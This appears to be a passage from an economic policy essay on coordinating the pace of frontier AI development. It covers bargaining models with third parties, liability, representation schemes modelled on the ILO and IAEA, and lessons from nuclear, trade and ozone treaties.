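Protecting incumbents could make AI safer. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms take more care when there are fewer of them. Customers might then pay higher prices for lower risk, and the firms would keep the extra profit.

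The incumbency charge is therefore a good reason to refuse a general exemption and to have a public body, rather than the companies, decide the pace, but it does little to show that the current pace is right. A narrower waiver could rule out any discussion of prices or customers, expire after a fixed time, and let new companies enter on the same safety terms.

### Giving outsiders weight

Outsiders can gain influence by joining the negotiations or by making developers pay for harm. The table compares these methods when the third party loses 2 per unit of speed. The two bargaining rows use Nash's rule, without payments.

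| Arrangement | Speeds | Total speed |
|---|---|---|
| The two developers bargain | (7.6, 2.9) | 10.5 |
| All three bargain, and each has a veto | (7.3, 2.5) | 9.8 |
| Developers pay the third party for harm, with no pact | (7, 3) | 10 |
| Developers pay for harm and maximise their combined utility | (4, 2) | 6 |

Giving the third party a seat in the negotiations helps it much less than giving it equal weight in the joint objective. If it has a veto, it gets about 12 percent of Developer 1's weight, because it gains so much from any slowdown that it has little reason to hold out for more. If the developers can sign without it, the seat may not help it at all. Their deal will already be efficient between the two of them, so the third party would have to pay them to slow down further.

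**Government as a party.** A government can bargain for its citizens, but signing an agreement doesn't by itself give their interests weight in the joint objective. On the day Trump signed the White House accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A government may care more about investment, or about beating China, than about its citizens' exposure to risk. Former FTC chair Lina Khan rejected the accord and called on Congress to legislate, as it had for railways, medicines and nuclear power (ABC News (2026), *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*). A law doesn't need the companies' consent and avoids the antitrust problem, but it may still give foreigners' interests no weight.

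If developers are liable for all the harm they cause, outsiders' losses enter the developers' own utilities, and nobody has to negotiate for the outsiders. This works best when a court can trace the harm to a company that can pay for it. A company worth $50 billion can't compensate people for a loss of $1 trillion, so liability makes it count at most a twentieth of that loss. Liability also does nothing for outsiders who would gain from faster development, because a developer doesn't have to compensate them for medicines that arrive late.

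**Public representation.** The International Labour Organization has given non-governmental groups votes since 1919. Each country sends four delegates, two for its government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes separately. A similar AI body could include delegates for users and for workers whose jobs are at risk. But the conventions that delegates adopt bind only the countries that ratify them, and the United States has ratified 14 of more than 190.

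**States without frontier developers.** The International Atomic Energy Agency's board has 35 seats. Usually 13 go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and member states elect countries from every region to the other 22. An AI agency could divide its board seats the same way, which would give some influence to countries that face the risks but have no developers to slow down. Some of these countries might care most about safety and others about cheap access to AI.

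Future people can't use any of these methods, because they can't sign, sue, pay or threaten to leave. Somebody alive now has to choose their weight. A government that discounts future welfare by 3 percent a year gives a person harmed in a century about 5 percent of the weight of someone harmed today. At 1 percent a year, it gives them 37 percent. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but can't block anything.

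### More parties, harder agreements

Each added party brings the joint objective closer to everyone's interests, but that party might also refuse the deal. If each party independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting a text, two parties will both accept it 81 percent of the time, and ten will all accept it only 35 percent of the time. A single party with opposed interests can block a deal. If the third party gains 2 per unit of speed and has a veto, it will reject any slowdown unless someone compensates it, and the developers gain too little from the move to (6, 4) to cover the third party's loss.

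Nuclear test bans show both sides of this trade-off. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in less than two weeks to ban tests everywhere except underground. The ban reduced radioactive fallout for people around the world, although most of their governments took no part in the talks. The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear tests, but it can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and thirty years later some still haven't. The number of parties is only part of the explanation. The same three countries had failed to agree on a complete ban from 1958 onwards, largely because they disagreed about inspections.

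Trade talks followed a similar pattern. Twenty-three countries completed a round of tariff cuts in about seven months in 1947. The round that began in 1986 eventually involved 123 countries and took more than seven years, and the one that began in 2001 never finished. Later rounds also covered harder subjects than tariffs, so this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the number of countries.

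The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer avoided much of the problem by starting with the two dozen countries that signed it in 1987. A fund for poorer countries helped persuade the rest to join. The members also changed the voting rules so that tighter limits need a majority of the richer countries and a majority of the poorer ones.

An AI agreement could likewise begin with the few countries that have frontier developers, which would make it faster to negotiate. But these founders might write rules that suit themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them and barred every other member from having them. India refused to sign and later developed its own.
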